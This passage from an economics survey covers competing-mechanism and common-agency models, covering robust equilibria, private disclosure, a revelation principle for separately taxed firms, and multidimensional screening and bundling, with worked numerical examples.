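| **Principal 1: A** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Principal 1: B** | 1, −1 | −1, 0 |

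Each principal also has a third action that gives both of them 0. To earn 1 each, principal 1 must choose A and principal 2 must choose C. But principal 2 would then switch to D unless principal 1 responded by dropping A. Only agent 1 can tell principal 1 about the switch, and when principal 2 chooses D, agent 1 gets 2 from A and −2 from either alternative. She therefore sends whatever message leads to A, and principal 2 earns 2. Attar and colleagues prove that both principals earn 0 in every equilibrium, however many messages the agents can send.

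### Han's robust equilibria

Yamashita's equilibria depend on how the agents respond after a principal deviates. Han (2021), in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, limits this dependence by defining a robust equilibrium, which is stricter than a perfect Bayesian equilibrium but less strict than a strongly robust one. In a robust equilibrium, no principal can profit by deviating if the agents communicate with the other principals as before, however they communicate with the deviator, provided that the agents are still in equilibrium.

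Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with three voters is robust in this sense. If principal 1 deviates, the agents recommend defection to principal 2, and principal 1 then earns at most 1, whatever the agents tell her. Cooperation is not strongly robust, because the agents could instead keep recommending cooperation to principal 2, and principal 1 would then earn 3 by defecting.

Han assumes at least three agents with additively separable payoffs, although each term may depend on all the agents' types. An agent's incentive to report truthfully to one principal then doesn't depend on what the other principals do, so Han can define incentive compatibility separately for each principal's direct mechanism. It requires that truth be optimal on average if the other agents are truthful. He proves that the robust equilibrium outcomes are exactly the combinations of incentive-compatible direct mechanisms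 that give each principal at least her minmax value. This is the lowest payoff the other principals can force on her when all of them use such mechanisms and she makes her best reply. To support such an outcome, each principal asks the agents for their types and the name of any principal who has deviated, and punishes a principal whom a majority names.

Direct mechanisms thus describe the outcomes, but the principals may still need more complicated mechanisms to reach them. For example, mutual cooperation meets Han's condition, but two principals restricted to direct mechanisms would both defect. Han also considers equilibria in which the agents' messages to a principal who has not deviated never depend on what the other principals offer. These equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as truthful equilibria in incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

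Punishments are also ineffective if each principal cares only about her own action and the agents' types. Her rivals then cannot lower her minmax value, so every robust equilibrium must give her as much as her best incentive-compatible direct mechanism.

Han's mechanisms are unusual in that a principal can send a message to her own mechanism while the agents send theirs. His full description relies on this message, which lets her pick any incentive-compatible direct mechanism and so guarantees her minmax value. Han finds that the description fails even with separable payoffs in the standard game, where the agents' messages alone determine her action.

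### Principals with their own agents

Agents can punish a rival's deviation only if they know about it. Forges and colleagues study principals who each have their own agents, as in Myerson's example, and assume that an agent sees only her own principal's mechanism. For example, two manufacturers might each have their own retailer. Manufacturer 1 could offer its retailer special terms to use if manufacturer 2 changes its contract, but the retailer would not know when to ask for them. The retailer's only private information when she reports to her manufacturer is her type.

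Several versions of the revelation principle hold in this setting, even though everyone's payoff may depend on what happens in the other groups:

- If the other groups' behaviour is fixed, incentive-compatible direct mechanisms reproduce every Nash equilibrium outcome that any mechanism can produce within a group.
- When the principals choose their mechanisms strategically, direct mechanisms still reproduce every perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcome, provided that in each group either every combination of types is possible or the agents take no hidden actions.
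- Restricting principals to direct mechanisms adds no new outcomes if each group either has only one agent or has a principal who can only make recommendations.

These results depend on the principals keeping their mechanisms secret. Forges and colleagues show that direct mechanisms can again miss equilibria if the principals announce their mechanisms to all the agents. Those agents are like a shopper who compares two firms' prices.

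### Telling one agent and not the others

A principal can tell some agents more than others about how her mechanism works. For example, an auctioneer might reveal the reserve price to only some bidders. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) calls this private disclosure and shows that it can protect a principal from the punishments in Yamashita's theorem.

In their example, principal 1 chooses A or B and principal 2 chooses C or D. The state is low or high with equal probability. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, but agent 3 does not. Each cell lists principal 2's payoff and then the payoff that each of the three agents gets. Principal 1's payoff is the negative of principal 2's.

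| | Low state, C | Low state, D | High state, C | High state, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: A** | 5, 8 | 5, 1 | 6, 4.5 | 6, 4.5 |
| **Principal 1: B** | 6, 4.5 | 6, 4.5 | 5, 1 | 5, 8 |

To hold principal 2 to a payoff of 5, principal 1 must choose A in the low state and B in the high state. If principal 2 openly commits to C, the agents would rather have A in the high state, because it gives them 4.5 instead of 1. Principal 1 can still get truthful reports by choosing A only if agents 1 and 2 both report the low state, since neither can then get A by lying alone. If principal 2 commits to D, principal 1 can use the opposite rule and choose B only if both report the high state. The three agents can each tell principal 1 which rule to use, and she follows the majority.

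Now suppose principal 2 chooses C with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, and tells only agent 1 which it is. Principal 1 can no longer hold her to 5:

1. In the low state with D, agent 1 prefers B to A. In the high state with C, she prefers A to B. Both preferences favour principal 2, who would earn 6. Principal 1 must therefore give agent 1 no influence over her choice.
2. Agent 3 doesn't know the state, so principal 1 has to rely on agent 2 alone.
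3. Agent 2 knows the state but not principal 2's action. In the high state, B gives her $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times8\approx3.3$ on average, while A gives her 4.5. She therefore reports the low state, principal 1 chooses A, and principal 2 earns 6.

Attar and colleagues prove that private disclosure guarantees principal 2 at least $5\tfrac16$ in every equilibrium, whatever mechanism principal 1 uses. Principal 2 benefits because agent 1 knows something that the other two agents do not. If principal 2 told all three agents her action, principal 1 could learn it from the majority of their reports and hold her to 5 again.

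Private disclosure can also help principals coordinate. In another example, principal 2 sends each of two agents the number 1 or 2. She takes one action if the numbers match, which happens with probability 2/3, and a different action if they don't. An agent who sees only her own number still thinks a match has probability 2/3. But if both agents pass their numbers to principal 1, she can work out which action principal 2 is taking and coordinate with her.

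Only agent 2 knows the state in this example. In the low state, she expects 4.5 whether she reports truthfully or lies, so she is willing to tell the truth. If she knew that the numbers matched, she would lie to get 5 instead of 3. Both principals earn 10, the most they can get. They cannot both earn 10 without private disclosure, even with the universal message spaces of Epstein and Peters.

Attar and colleagues derive a new revelation principle for markets with at least two agents. Each principal sends private signals to the agents, then asks each agent for her type and the signals she has received from the other principals. One round of signals and reports can reproduce the equilibrium outcomes of any longer exchange. The principals do not need to randomise over mechanisms, and the agents report truthfully in equilibrium.

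With only one agent, a principal cannot hide information from another agent or split a coded message between two agents. Private disclosure therefore has no role, and the menu theorem applies. According to Attar and colleagues, however, some outcomes with a single agent are possible only if the principals reveal information about their menus gradually.

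## April 2026: a revelation principle for firms taxed good by good

The 2008 theorem of Attar and colleagues lets principals use plain direct mechanisms when one agent has separable preferences, but it covers only finite games without coincidental ties. It therefore does not cover a market in which valuations and quantities can take any value between 0 and 1. Gao and Luo needed a revelation principle for such a market to study taxes, and proved one in the first version of their paper, dated 22 April 2026. They cite none of the earlier work on common agency.

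### Why a regulator needs the result

Gao and Luo study a regulator who wants to spread the gains from a market more evenly but cannot tax incomes, as in Washington state. It can tax or subsidise purchases and must pay out whatever the taxes raise. The regulator sees how much a consumer buys but not what the purchase is worth to her.

Suppose a bicycle firm has no costs and consumers' valuations are uniform on $[0,1]$. Without a tax, the firm charges 0.5 and the average consumer gains 0.125. If the regulator charges buyers a tax of 0.4 per bicycle, a consumer buys at price $p$ only if she values the bicycle at $p+0.4$ or more. The firm then earns $p(0.6-p)$ per consumer, which it maximizes by charging 0.3. The share of consumers who buy falls from 50% to 30%, but the tax raises $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ per consumer, which the regulator returns to all consumers in equal rebates. The average gain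 rises to $0.045+0.12=0.165$. People who buy nothing now get 0.12 instead of zero, while a consumer with a valuation of 1 gets 0.42 instead of 0.5. The firm's profit falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

Gao and Luo compare two policies by adding up the gains of the consumers who gain least, such as the bottom 10% or the bottom half. One policy is fairer than another if this sum is at least as large for every such fraction of consumers. Economists call this criterion second-order stochastic dominance. By this criterion, the tax with its rebate is fairer than no tax.

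With several goods, fairness also depends on how consumers' valuations of the different goods are related. In an example from the April version, two goods each sell for 0.5 without taxes, and valuations of each good are uniformly distributed. The half of consumers who gain least receive a quarter of the total consumer surplus if valuations of the two goods are perfectly negatively correlated, and nothing if every consumer values both goods equally.

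To make these comparisons, the regulator must predict how the firms will respond to each tax. If each firm could use any mechanism, including one with unused offers, the regulator would have to consider an enormous set of responses. Proposition 1 of the April version reduces this set to truthful direct mechanisms.

### The model with several firms

There are $n$ firms, each selling a different good. A consumer's type is a list of valuations, $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$, and the valuations may be correlated. The game runs as follows:

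1. The regulator sets a tax policy $\sigma_i$ for each good $i$. It pays the consumer $\sigma_i(q_i)$ when she buys quantity $q_i$, so a negative value is a tax and a positive value is a subsidy or rebate.
2. The firms see the taxes and simultaneously choose mechanisms. Firm $i$'s mechanism $\Gamma_i$ turns a message into a quantity $q_i$ and a payment $t_i$.
3. The consumer, who knows her type, sees all the mechanisms and sends a message $m_i(\theta)$ to each firm.
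4. She receives the quantities, pays the firms and settles her taxes.

Her payoff is

$$U(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\theta_i v_i(q_i)-t_i+\sigma_i(q_i)\bigr],$$

where $v_i$ is increasing, and $q_i$ and $t_i$ are what firm $i$'s mechanism gives her in response to $m_i(\theta)$. Firm $i$'s payoff is its expected revenue, $\mathbb{E}[t_i]$.

The consumer's utility and payments separate firm by firm, as they did without taxes. Taxes separate too, because the tax on bicycles depends only on how many bicycles she buys. The tax on each good can still be complicated. It could, for example, exempt the first half unit and tax the rest heavily. But a bicycle tax that applies only to people who also buy a piano would not be separable.

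Gao and Luo call a firm's rule a "game" and use "mechanism" for the combination of taxes, rules and messages. They call the firms' mechanisms "optimal" given the taxes if the firms offer them on the path of a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game that begins once the regulator has set the taxes. These mechanisms need not maximise the firms' joint profit, and the taxes need not be the best ones for the regulator.

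### Proposition 1

Take any separable taxes, any mechanisms for the firms and any messages that are best for the consumer. Proposition 1 has two parts:

- There is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism for each firm such that every type of consumer receives the same quantities and makes the same payments as before.
- If the original mechanisms were optimal given the taxes, so are the direct mechanisms.

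With a single firm, the second part follows from the first, because the direct mechanism yields the same revenue as the original. But when there are several firms, replacing rivals' original mechanisms with direct ones might give a firm a profitable deviation it didn't have before, as in Martimort and Stole's game.

The proof uses the consumer's gain from her dealings with firm $i$ alone, which we can write as

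$$w_i(q_i,t_i;\theta_i)=\theta_i v_i(q_i)-t_i+\sigma_i(q_i).$$

**Step 1: truth is optimal in the direct mechanisms.** As in the proof for one principal, firm $i$'s direct mechanism gives a consumer who reports $\theta$ whatever she would have got originally by sending the message $m_i(\theta)$. With several firms, she can tell each one a different lie. If she reports $\theta'$ to the bicycle firm and $\theta''$ to the piano firm, she gets what she would have got originally by sending $m_1(\theta')$ and $m_2(\theta'')$. Her original messages were at least as good for her as these, so she can't do better by lying to either firm or both.

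**Step 2.** Suppose, for contradiction, that the direct mechanisms are not optimal. Then some firm $j$ can earn more by offering another mechanism, $\hat\Gamma_j$, while its rivals keep their direct mechanisms.

The third step carries the deviation back to the original game. Firm $j$ makes the same offers there, while its rivals use their original mechanisms, which may include unused offers. Gao and Luo reproduce firm $j$'s offers by giving each type a message that leads to the outcome she would have received from firm $j$ after the deviation in the direct game.

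**Step 4: the consumer's best message to firm $j$ is the same in both games.** Her payoff is a sum, and each message affects only one of its terms. She can therefore maximise the terms one at a time:

$$\max_{m_1,\dots,m_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\bigl(\Gamma_i(m_i);\theta_i\bigr)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{m_i}\,w_i\bigl(\Gamma_i(m_i);\theta_i\bigr).$$

If she could do better than the outcome step 3 assigns her after the deviation in the original game, she could also do better by changing only her message to firm $j$. But the same change was available in the direct game, where she was already choosing her best message, so she cannot do better. Firm $j$'s deviation therefore earns as much in the original game as in the direct game, which is more than the firm's equilibrium profit. This contradicts the assumption that the original mechanisms were optimal.

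For example, suppose the bicycle carries the tax of 0.4 and sells for 0.3, while the piano is untaxed and sells for 0.5. The piano firm's order form also offers a 50% chance of a piano for 0.3. No type chooses this lottery, just as no type chooses it under a single seller. The bicycle firm now considers other prices.

| Bicycle price | Consumer buys if the bicycle is worth at least | Bicycle firm's revenue |
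|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Adding the piano lottery does not change the table. A consumer who values the bicycle at 0.75 and the piano at 0.6 stops buying the bicycle when its price rises to 0.4. She still gains 0.1 from buying the piano outright and nothing from the lottery, so she has no reason to switch. By contrast, when two firms sold the same good, a price rise at one firm made the consumer want a second unit from the other.

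Gao and Luo note that, without separability, the consumer may be able to gain only by changing her messages to several firms at once. Simplifying the rivals' mechanisms can then change firm $j$'s problem, as it does when a tax depends on the whole bundle.

### When two offers are equally good

Step 4 shows that the consumer has the same best messages to firm $j$ in both games. But if several messages are equally good, she may send different ones in the two games, and her choice may affect the firm's revenue. The April proof does not discuss such ties. The argument below is an interpretation of the proof that covers them.

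Suppose that 60% of consumers value a bicycle at 1, the rest value it at 0.5, and there is no tax. At a price of 0.5 everyone buys, and the firm earns 0.5. At a price of 1 the first group is indifferent, so suppose they would buy in the direct game but refuse in the original game. Raising the price to 1 then earns the firm 0.6 in the direct game and nothing in the original. Copying this deviation from the direct game to the original game therefore does not produce a contradiction.

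The definition of "optimal" allows a way out. The direct mechanisms need to be part of only one subgame perfect equilibrium, so we can choose the consumer's plan for the direct game, provided that it is optimal after every set of offers. Let her plan be as follows:

- If a firm offers its direct mechanism, she reports her type truthfully to that firm.
- If a firm offers anything else, she sends it the message she would have sent in the original game after the same deviation.

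Under the second rule, the consumer sends a deviating firm the message that her equilibrium plan for the original game specifies when every firm still offering its direct mechanism offers its original one instead. That message was among her best messages to the deviating firm in the original game, and by step 4 it still is, because the other firms' offers do not affect that firm's term in her payoff. Truthful reports to the remaining firms are optimal by step 1, which also applies to each term separately. Her new plan is therefore optimal after every set of offers, including those in which several firms deviate.

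If one firm deviates from its direct mechanism, it earns what it would have earned from the same deviation in the original game. No such deviation was profitable there, and the direct mechanisms give every firm its original profit. The direct mechanisms and this plan therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

### How often ties matter

When valuations vary continuously, ties are often too rare to matter. Suppose that firm $j$ offers two different quantities, $q$ for a payment of $t$ and $q'$ for a payment of $t'$. The consumer is indifferent between them only if

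$$\theta_j=\frac{\bigl[t-\sigma_j(q)\bigr]-\bigl[t'-\sigma_j(q')\bigr]}{v_j(q)-v_j(q')}.$$

This is a single number, and a consumer's valuation equals it with probability zero. A firm that offers a finite list of quantities and prices can therefore ignore ties.

But lotteries can make every consumer indifferent. Suppose that $v_j(q)=q$ and that the regulator taxes a full unit at 0.4 but exempts half a unit. A firm offers half a unit for 0.3, or a 50% chance of a full unit for 0.1. The expected tax on the lottery is 0.2, so every consumer gets $0.5\,\theta_j-0.3$ from either offer. The firm earns 0.3 from selling the half unit and 0.1 from selling the lottery.

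Even then, a firm can deal with ties by offering a small discount. Suppose that it cuts all its payments by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Let $x$ be an offer that was best for some type before the cut and $y$ the one she chooses afterwards. Write $g(x)$ and $g(y)$ for what these offers are worth to her after tax but before she pays the firm. Her two choices imply

$$g(x)-t_x\ge g(y)-t_y,$$

$$g(y)-(1-\varepsilon)t_y\ge g(x)-(1-\varepsilon)t_x.$$

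Adding the inequalities gives $\varepsilon t_y\ge\varepsilon t_x$, so $t_y\ge t_x$. The discount saves her more on expensive offers, so it never leads her to an offer with a lower original price. However she breaks ties, the firm keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the revenue it would have earned if she had broken every tie in its favour.

In the example with two groups of consumers, a bicycle firm whose customers refuse to pay exactly 1 can charge 0.99 and earn 0.594. The price of 0.5 was therefore not an equilibrium in the original game, so the proof does reach the contradiction it seemed to lack. More generally, if a deviation is profitable when the consumer breaks ties in the firm's favor, a slightly cheaper version is profitable however she breaks them. This argument requires only that she still have a best choice after the discount, which a finite menu guarantees.

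### Firms that care only about their own revenue

The consumer may also be indifferent between two of a rival's offers. In the original game, she might respond to a new bicycle price by switching from one piano offer to another that she likes equally well. If the direct mechanism omits the second piano offer, she cannot make this switch. This does not affect the bicycle firm in Gao and Luo's model, because its payoff is only the money it receives from the consumer.

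An invented example shows what could happen otherwise. Suppose the bicycle firm and the piano firm share a delivery van, and the bicycle firm saves 0.01 if the piano goes out on Monday. The piano firm lets the consumer choose between Monday and Tuesday, and she doesn't care which. The tax on the bicycle is again 0.4. The consumer plans to choose Monday if the bicycle costs 0.25 and Tuesday at any other price.

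| Bicycle price | Revenue | Saving if she can choose the day | Saving if the piano always comes on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |

When the consumer can choose the day, the bicycle firm earns 0.0975 by charging 0.25 and at most 0.09 by charging anything else, so it keeps its price at 0.25. Nobody chooses Tuesday in equilibrium, so the piano firm's direct mechanism omits it. The bicycle firm can then earn 0.1 by raising its price to 0.3, so the direct mechanisms are not an equilibrium, even though the consumer's utility, payments and taxes are all separable.

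The result therefore depends on a further kind of separation, between the firms' profits. Gao and Luo build this into the model by assuming that each firm maximises its own revenue. The prisoner's dilemma with an indifferent agent lacked this separation too. Unlike the 2008 theorem, Gao and Luo's model allows ties, but it excludes firms that care about their rivals' sales. It also gives a firm no reason to encourage the consumer to lie to its rivals, whereas a principal in Martimort and Stole's analysis might have one.

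### Several agents and the choice of equilibrium

With one consumer and fixed offers, a firm can be unsure how she will respond only if there are ties. When there are several agents, each agent's best message may depend on what the others send, so a mechanism can have several equilibria even without ties. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, studied what this means for a single principal.

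In his main example, two agents each have a type of 0 or 1, drawn independently with equal probability. The principal asks for their types and implements the pair of reports as the outcome. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Suppose the principal gets 3 if both tell the truth, 1 if both lie and 0 otherwise. Truth-telling and lying are both equilibria. In every other equilibrium, each agent tells the truth half the time on average, and the principal earns $\tfrac14\times3+\tfrac14\times1=1$.

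Now the principal adds a third message, C. Whitmeyer chooses the payoffs so that sending C is always better for an agent than lying, and telling the truth is better than sending C once nobody lies. The only remaining equilibrium is truthful, and the principal earns 3 for certain. The usual proof of the revelation principle would delete C because nobody sends it, but this would bring back the equilibria in which the principal earns 1. Deleting C is harmless only if the principal expects the agents to play the equilibrium she likes best.

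Whitmeyer proves that this holds generally. He considers principals who value a mechanism between its worst and best equilibrium payoffs, and whose valuation changes continuously with the set of equilibrium payoffs. For such a principal, the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the principal always values a mechanism by its best equilibrium.

Payments can make this optimism unnecessary. Suppose that agents' types are independent, each agent cares only about her own type, and payments enter everyone's payoff additively. Whitmeyer shows that the principal can then get arbitrarily close to any payoff she could earn in an equilibrium of some mechanism by using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful. He adjusts the agents' payments to eliminate every other equilibrium while keeping the expected payments the same when everyone is truthful. The firm's small discount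 works similarly with a single consumer, since it secures nearly all the revenue from favourable choices without relying on her to make them.

### The August revision

In Gao and Luo's revision of 31 August 2026, a monopolist sells one good to a consumer whose type is a single valuation. Proposition 1 is still called the revelation principle, but it now concerns one firm. The statement for several firms appears only in the April version. As of early December 2026, Luo's website also gives the abstract about a monopolist.

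The revision also changes the definition of "optimal". A mechanism is now optimal given a tax if it earns the most that any mechanism could earn when the consumer breaks ties among her best messages in the firm's favour. The April definition refers to subgame perfect equilibrium, so the consumer's plan has to specify how she breaks ties after every deviation.

The revision also requires every mechanism to include a message that lets the consumer receive none of the good and pay nothing. The April model had no such outside option, although a calculation later in that version assumed that a consumer who does not participate receives and pays nothing. Without an outside option, a firm could always charge more, whatever message the consumer sent, so it would have no best mechanism.

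The proof for several firms still works if each firm's mechanism lets the consumer refuse to buy. A firm that replaces its original mechanism with a direct one keeps this option alongside the type reports. The consumer could already have refused in the original mechanism, so refusing is no better for her than reporting her type truthfully. She can also decide whether to refuse one firm without considering the others, because refusing the bicycle firm, for example, changes only the bicycle term of her payoff.

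## Many-dimensional consumers: why each firm needs only its own valuation

By Proposition 1, each firm can use a direct mechanism, but the consumer must still report all her valuations. The bicycle firm could therefore ask what a piano is worth to her and use the answer to decide whether she gets a bicycle. Gao and Luo rule this out in Proposition 2 of the April version, which shows that if a mechanism is separable and incentive compatible, what firm $i$ sells to a consumer depends only on her valuation of good $i$. Each firm can therefore treat her type as a single number.

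### The proof

Suppose a consumer of type $\theta$ reports $\theta'$ to firm $i$ and so receives the quantity $q'=q_i(\theta')$ for the payment $t'=t_i(\theta')$. Her gain from that firm is

$$\theta_i\,v_i(q')+\sigma_i(q')-t'.$$

Her other valuations do not appear in this expression, except through what she chooses to report.

1. As in the proof of Proposition 1, the consumer can report differently to each firm, so the truth must be her best report to each one taken alone.
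2. Her gain from firm $i$ cannot vary with her other valuations. Suppose two consumers both value a bicycle at 0.7, but one values a piano at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. If the piano lover gained more from the bicycle firm, the other consumer could claim to be a piano lover when she talks to the bicycle firm and still tell the piano firm the truth. She would then gain as much from the bicycle firm as the piano lover does, so the truth would not have been her best report. We can therefore write the gain as $W_i(\theta_i)$.
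3. For any fixed report, the gain is a straight line in $\theta_i$ with slope $v_i(q_i(\theta'))$. Since $W_i$ is the highest of these lines at each point, its graph is convex. The line for the truthful report touches $W_i$ at $\theta_i$ and never rises above it, so wherever $W_i$ has a slope, the two slopes are equal:

$$W_i'(\theta_i)=v_i(q_i(\theta)).$$

4. The left side depends only on $\theta_i$. Since $v_i$ is increasing, the quantity $q_i$ also depends only on $\theta_i$. So does the payment, which equals $\theta_i v_i(q_i)+\sigma_i(q_i)-W_i(\theta_i)$.

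The equation in step 3 is the envelope formula. For instance, at a bicycle price of 0.5, $W_i$ is zero up to a valuation of 0.5 and then rises one for one with the valuation, so its slope is 0 for consumers who buy nothing and 1 for those who buy a bicycle.

### The exception at ties

At a valuation of exactly 0.5, the graph has a kink and the formula doesn't apply. A consumer with this valuation gains nothing whether or not she buys. The bicycle firm could sell to her if she values a piano at more than 0.5 and turn her away otherwise, and she would still have no reason to lie. The proof in the April version does not deal with such kinks, so the proposition needs an exception for them.

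A convex graph has at most countably many kinks. If valuations are continuously distributed, the consumers at the kinks therefore have probability zero, and how the firm treats them doesn't affect its expected payoff. With finitely many types, a kink can fall on a valuation that many consumers share. This still doesn't matter to a firm that cares only about revenue, because it wants every indifferent consumer to take the offer with the higher payment, however much she values pianos.

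A consumer's valuation of the other good can matter to a firm if the firm's costs depend on it. Suppose consumers value a bicycle at 0.5 or 0.6 and are either piano lovers or not, with all four combinations equally likely. The bicycle firm must provide free repairs. These cost nothing for piano lovers, who mostly stay at home, and 0.7 for everyone else. At a price of 0.5, consumers who value the bicycle at 0.5 are indifferent about buying it, and the firm would like them to buy only if they love pianos.

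| Bicycle firm's policy | Average profit per consumer |
|---|---|
| Charge 0.6 and sell to everyone who values a bicycle at 0.6 | 0.125 |
| Charge 0.5 and sell to everyone | 0.15 |
| Charge 0.5 but turn away indifferent consumers who don't love pianos | 0.2 |

The firm therefore gains by asking about pianos. It loses 0.2 on each consumer who values a bicycle at 0.6 and doesn't love pianos, but it cannot also turn these consumers away, because they gain 0.1 by buying and so would claim to be piano lovers.

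Lotteries can create ties at every valuation, as in the earlier example of a tax that exempted half a unit. The lottery and the half unit have the same expected consumption value, which is all the envelope formula fixes, so a firm could give piano lovers the lottery and everyone else the half unit. But the half unit brings in more money, so a firm that cares only about revenue would sell it to everyone.

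### Two goods with uniform valuations

Suppose valuations of the bicycle and the piano are each uniform on $[0,1]$, with any correlation between them. Let $v_i(q)=q$, and let the regulator charge the consumer a tax of $\tau$ per unit. Leaving any rebate aside, a consumer who values a good at zero gains nothing from it. The envelope formula then gives the payment to the firm as

$$t(\theta)=(\theta-\tau)\,q(\theta)-\int_0^\theta q(s)\,ds,$$

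where $\theta$ now stands for the valuation of that firm's good alone. The integral is the gain the firm must leave to the consumer. Selling one more unit to consumers with valuation $s$ raises the gain of everyone with a higher valuation, and these consumers make up a share $1-s$ of the market. Expected revenue is therefore

$$\int_0^1 q(\theta)\bigl[\theta-\tau-(1-\theta)\bigr]d\theta=\int_0^1 q(\theta)\,(2\theta-1-\tau)\,d\theta.$$

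Rochet and Stole, in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, describe this as the standard method for one-dimensional types. The firm chooses $q$ separately at each valuation, selling a full unit where the last bracket is positive and nothing where it is negative. The cutoff is

$$\theta=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

Under this rule, consumers with higher valuations never get less than those with lower ones, so the rule is incentive compatible, and a posted price implements it. No lottery or more elaborate menu would earn more.

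Without a tax, the cutoff is 1/2, so each firm charges 1/2 and earns 1/4 per consumer. With a tax of 1/3, the cutoff is 2/3. The consumer pays 2/3 for each good, of which 1/3 goes to the regulator and 1/3 to the firm. Each firm now sells to a third of consumers and earns 1/9 per consumer. The April version refers to a tax of at least 1/6, but 1/6 is the rise in the price the consumer pays for each good, including the tax. The tax is twice as large because the firm absorbs half of it by cutting its price.

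The August revision shows that a tax of 1/3 gives consumers the highest average gain if the regulator returns the revenue in equal rebates. Raising the tax from 1/3 to 1/2 lowers the average gain but raises the rebate. Above 1/2, the tax brings in less revenue, so everyone is worse off.

This calculation does not use the joint distribution of the two valuations. The bicycle firm needs to know how valuations of bicycles are distributed, but not whether people who like bicycles also like pianos.

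### What correlation does change

At prices of 1/2, the average consumer gains 1/8 from each good and 1/4 in total, whatever the correlation between valuations. But the correlation affects who gets these gains. If each consumer values the two goods equally, the half with valuations below 1/2 buy neither good and gain nothing. If each consumer's valuations add up to 1, everyone buys one good except those who value both at 1/2. A consumer who values the bicycle at 0.8 and the piano at 0.2 buys the bicycle and gains 0.3.

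The table below also shows the case of independent valuations. Its last two columns give the share of total consumer gains that goes to the half of consumers who gain least.

| Valuations of the two goods | Consumers who gain nothing without a tax | Bottom half's share without a tax | Bottom half's share with a tax of 1/3 and equal rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Independent | 25% | 12% | 34% |
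| Opposed | Almost none | 25% | 35% |

With the tax, correlation hardly matters to the bottom half. The average gain rises to 1/3, two-thirds of which is the rebate that everyone receives.

By Gao and Luo's criterion, identical valuations are at least as unfair as any other correlation. The 10% of consumers who gain least in total have a combined gain from bicycles at least as large as that of the 10% who gain least from bicycles, and the same is true of pianos. When valuations are identical, the same people gain least from both goods, so the bottom 10% get only the minimum from each. The same argument works for any other fraction of consumers.

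The regulator can sometimes judge policies one good at a time. Gao and Luo prove that if consumers' valuations of two goods are independent, a policy that makes the gains from each good fairer also makes total gains fairer. The same holds if the valuations are identical, because the total gain of any bottom fraction of consumers is then the sum of that fraction's gains from each good.

### One seller of both goods

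Now suppose a single untaxed seller owns both goods. It could charge 1/2 for each and earn 1/2 in total, as the two firms do. But it can also set a price for the pair.

| Valuations of the two goods | Two firms' combined revenue | Best menu for one seller | One seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 for each good | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.67 for either good, 0.86 for both | 0.549 |
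| Opposed | 0.5 | 1 for both | 1 |

When the valuations are opposed, the pair is worth 1 to every consumer. The single seller charges 1 for the pair, sells to everyone and leaves consumers no surplus. Two separate firms would leave the average consumer a surplus of 1/4.

Proposition 2 fails for the single seller. In the independent case, a consumer who values a bicycle at 0.4 buys the pair if she values a piano at 0.5, but buys nothing if she values it at 0.3. Step 2 of the proof does not apply because she makes one report to one seller. She cannot claim to be a piano lover only when buying a bicycle, since the same claim affects whether she gets a piano and what she pays for it.

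This makes the seller's problem much harder. If a good has ten possible valuations, the seller only has to stop each type from imitating the one just below, as long as buyers with higher valuations get at least as much of the good. That leaves nine lies to prevent. A seller of two such goods faces 100 types, each of which could imitate any of the other 99, so there are 9,900 possible lies. Rochet and Stole explain that the main difficulty is the lack of a natural order among the types, rather than the number of dimensions. The tempting lies depend on what the seller offers, so the seller cannot identify them in advance.

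Carroll (2016), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, notes that the best menu may also contain infinitely many lotteries over the goods, and that the seller may earn less when buyers' valuations rise. Chen and Gui (2025), in *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, make the problem more tractable by examining how revenue changes as the seller adjusts prices for different sets of bundles. They characterise the best menu for two goods with a symmetric distribution, under mild regularity conditions.

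### When one seller gains nothing by bundling

*When is Separate Sales Optimal?* (Kwak 2026) covers identical valuations as a special case. Its result applies when types can be ranked so that a higher type values every good more. Selling each good at its own price is then optimal for every distribution of these types if and only if, for each pair of goods, the ratio of their valuations never changes direction as the type rises. Identical valuations meet this condition because their ratio is always 1.

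For example, suppose three types value the bicycle at 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the piano at 0.5, 1 and 2. Higher types value the piano more relative to the bicycle. A seller might charge 0.8 for either good and 2.3 for both, so that the lowest type buys the bicycle, the middle type the piano and the highest type both. Whatever the share of each type, the seller earns more by charging 0.8 for the bicycle and 2 for the piano, with no discount for buying both. The lower two types then buy the bicycle and still pay 0.8, while the highest type buys both and pays 2.8. The highest type values the bicycle only 0.5 more than the middle type does, but the piano 1 more, so the seller can charge the highest type more when the middle type buys the bicycle instead of the piano.

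If the ratio changes direction, bundling can pay for some distributions. Suppose half of buyers value each good at 1, a quarter value the bicycle at 1.5 and the piano at 2, and a quarter value each good at 4. Separate prices earn at most 1 per good, or 2 in total. Now let the seller charge 1 for the bicycle, 1.5 for the piano and 5 for both, and suppose that indifferent buyers choose the more expensive option. The three groups buy the bicycle, the piano and both, in that order, and the seller earns

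$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac14\times1.5+\tfrac14\times5=2.125.$$

The pair costs more than the two goods bought separately, so the seller must be able to stop buyers from making two purchases.

With independent valuations, separate selling is harder to justify. Mikami (2026), in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*, recalls a 1989 result for one buyer and two goods with independent valuations: adding a discounted bundle to separate prices always raises revenue if the distributions meet certain continuity conditions. Mikami studies the case of two or more buyers when each good has only finitely many possible valuations. If at least two goods have a positive valuation below the highest, separate auctions are optimal if and only if a seller facing a single buyer would do best to sell each good only at its highest possible valuation.

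Under a standard regularity condition, this happens when

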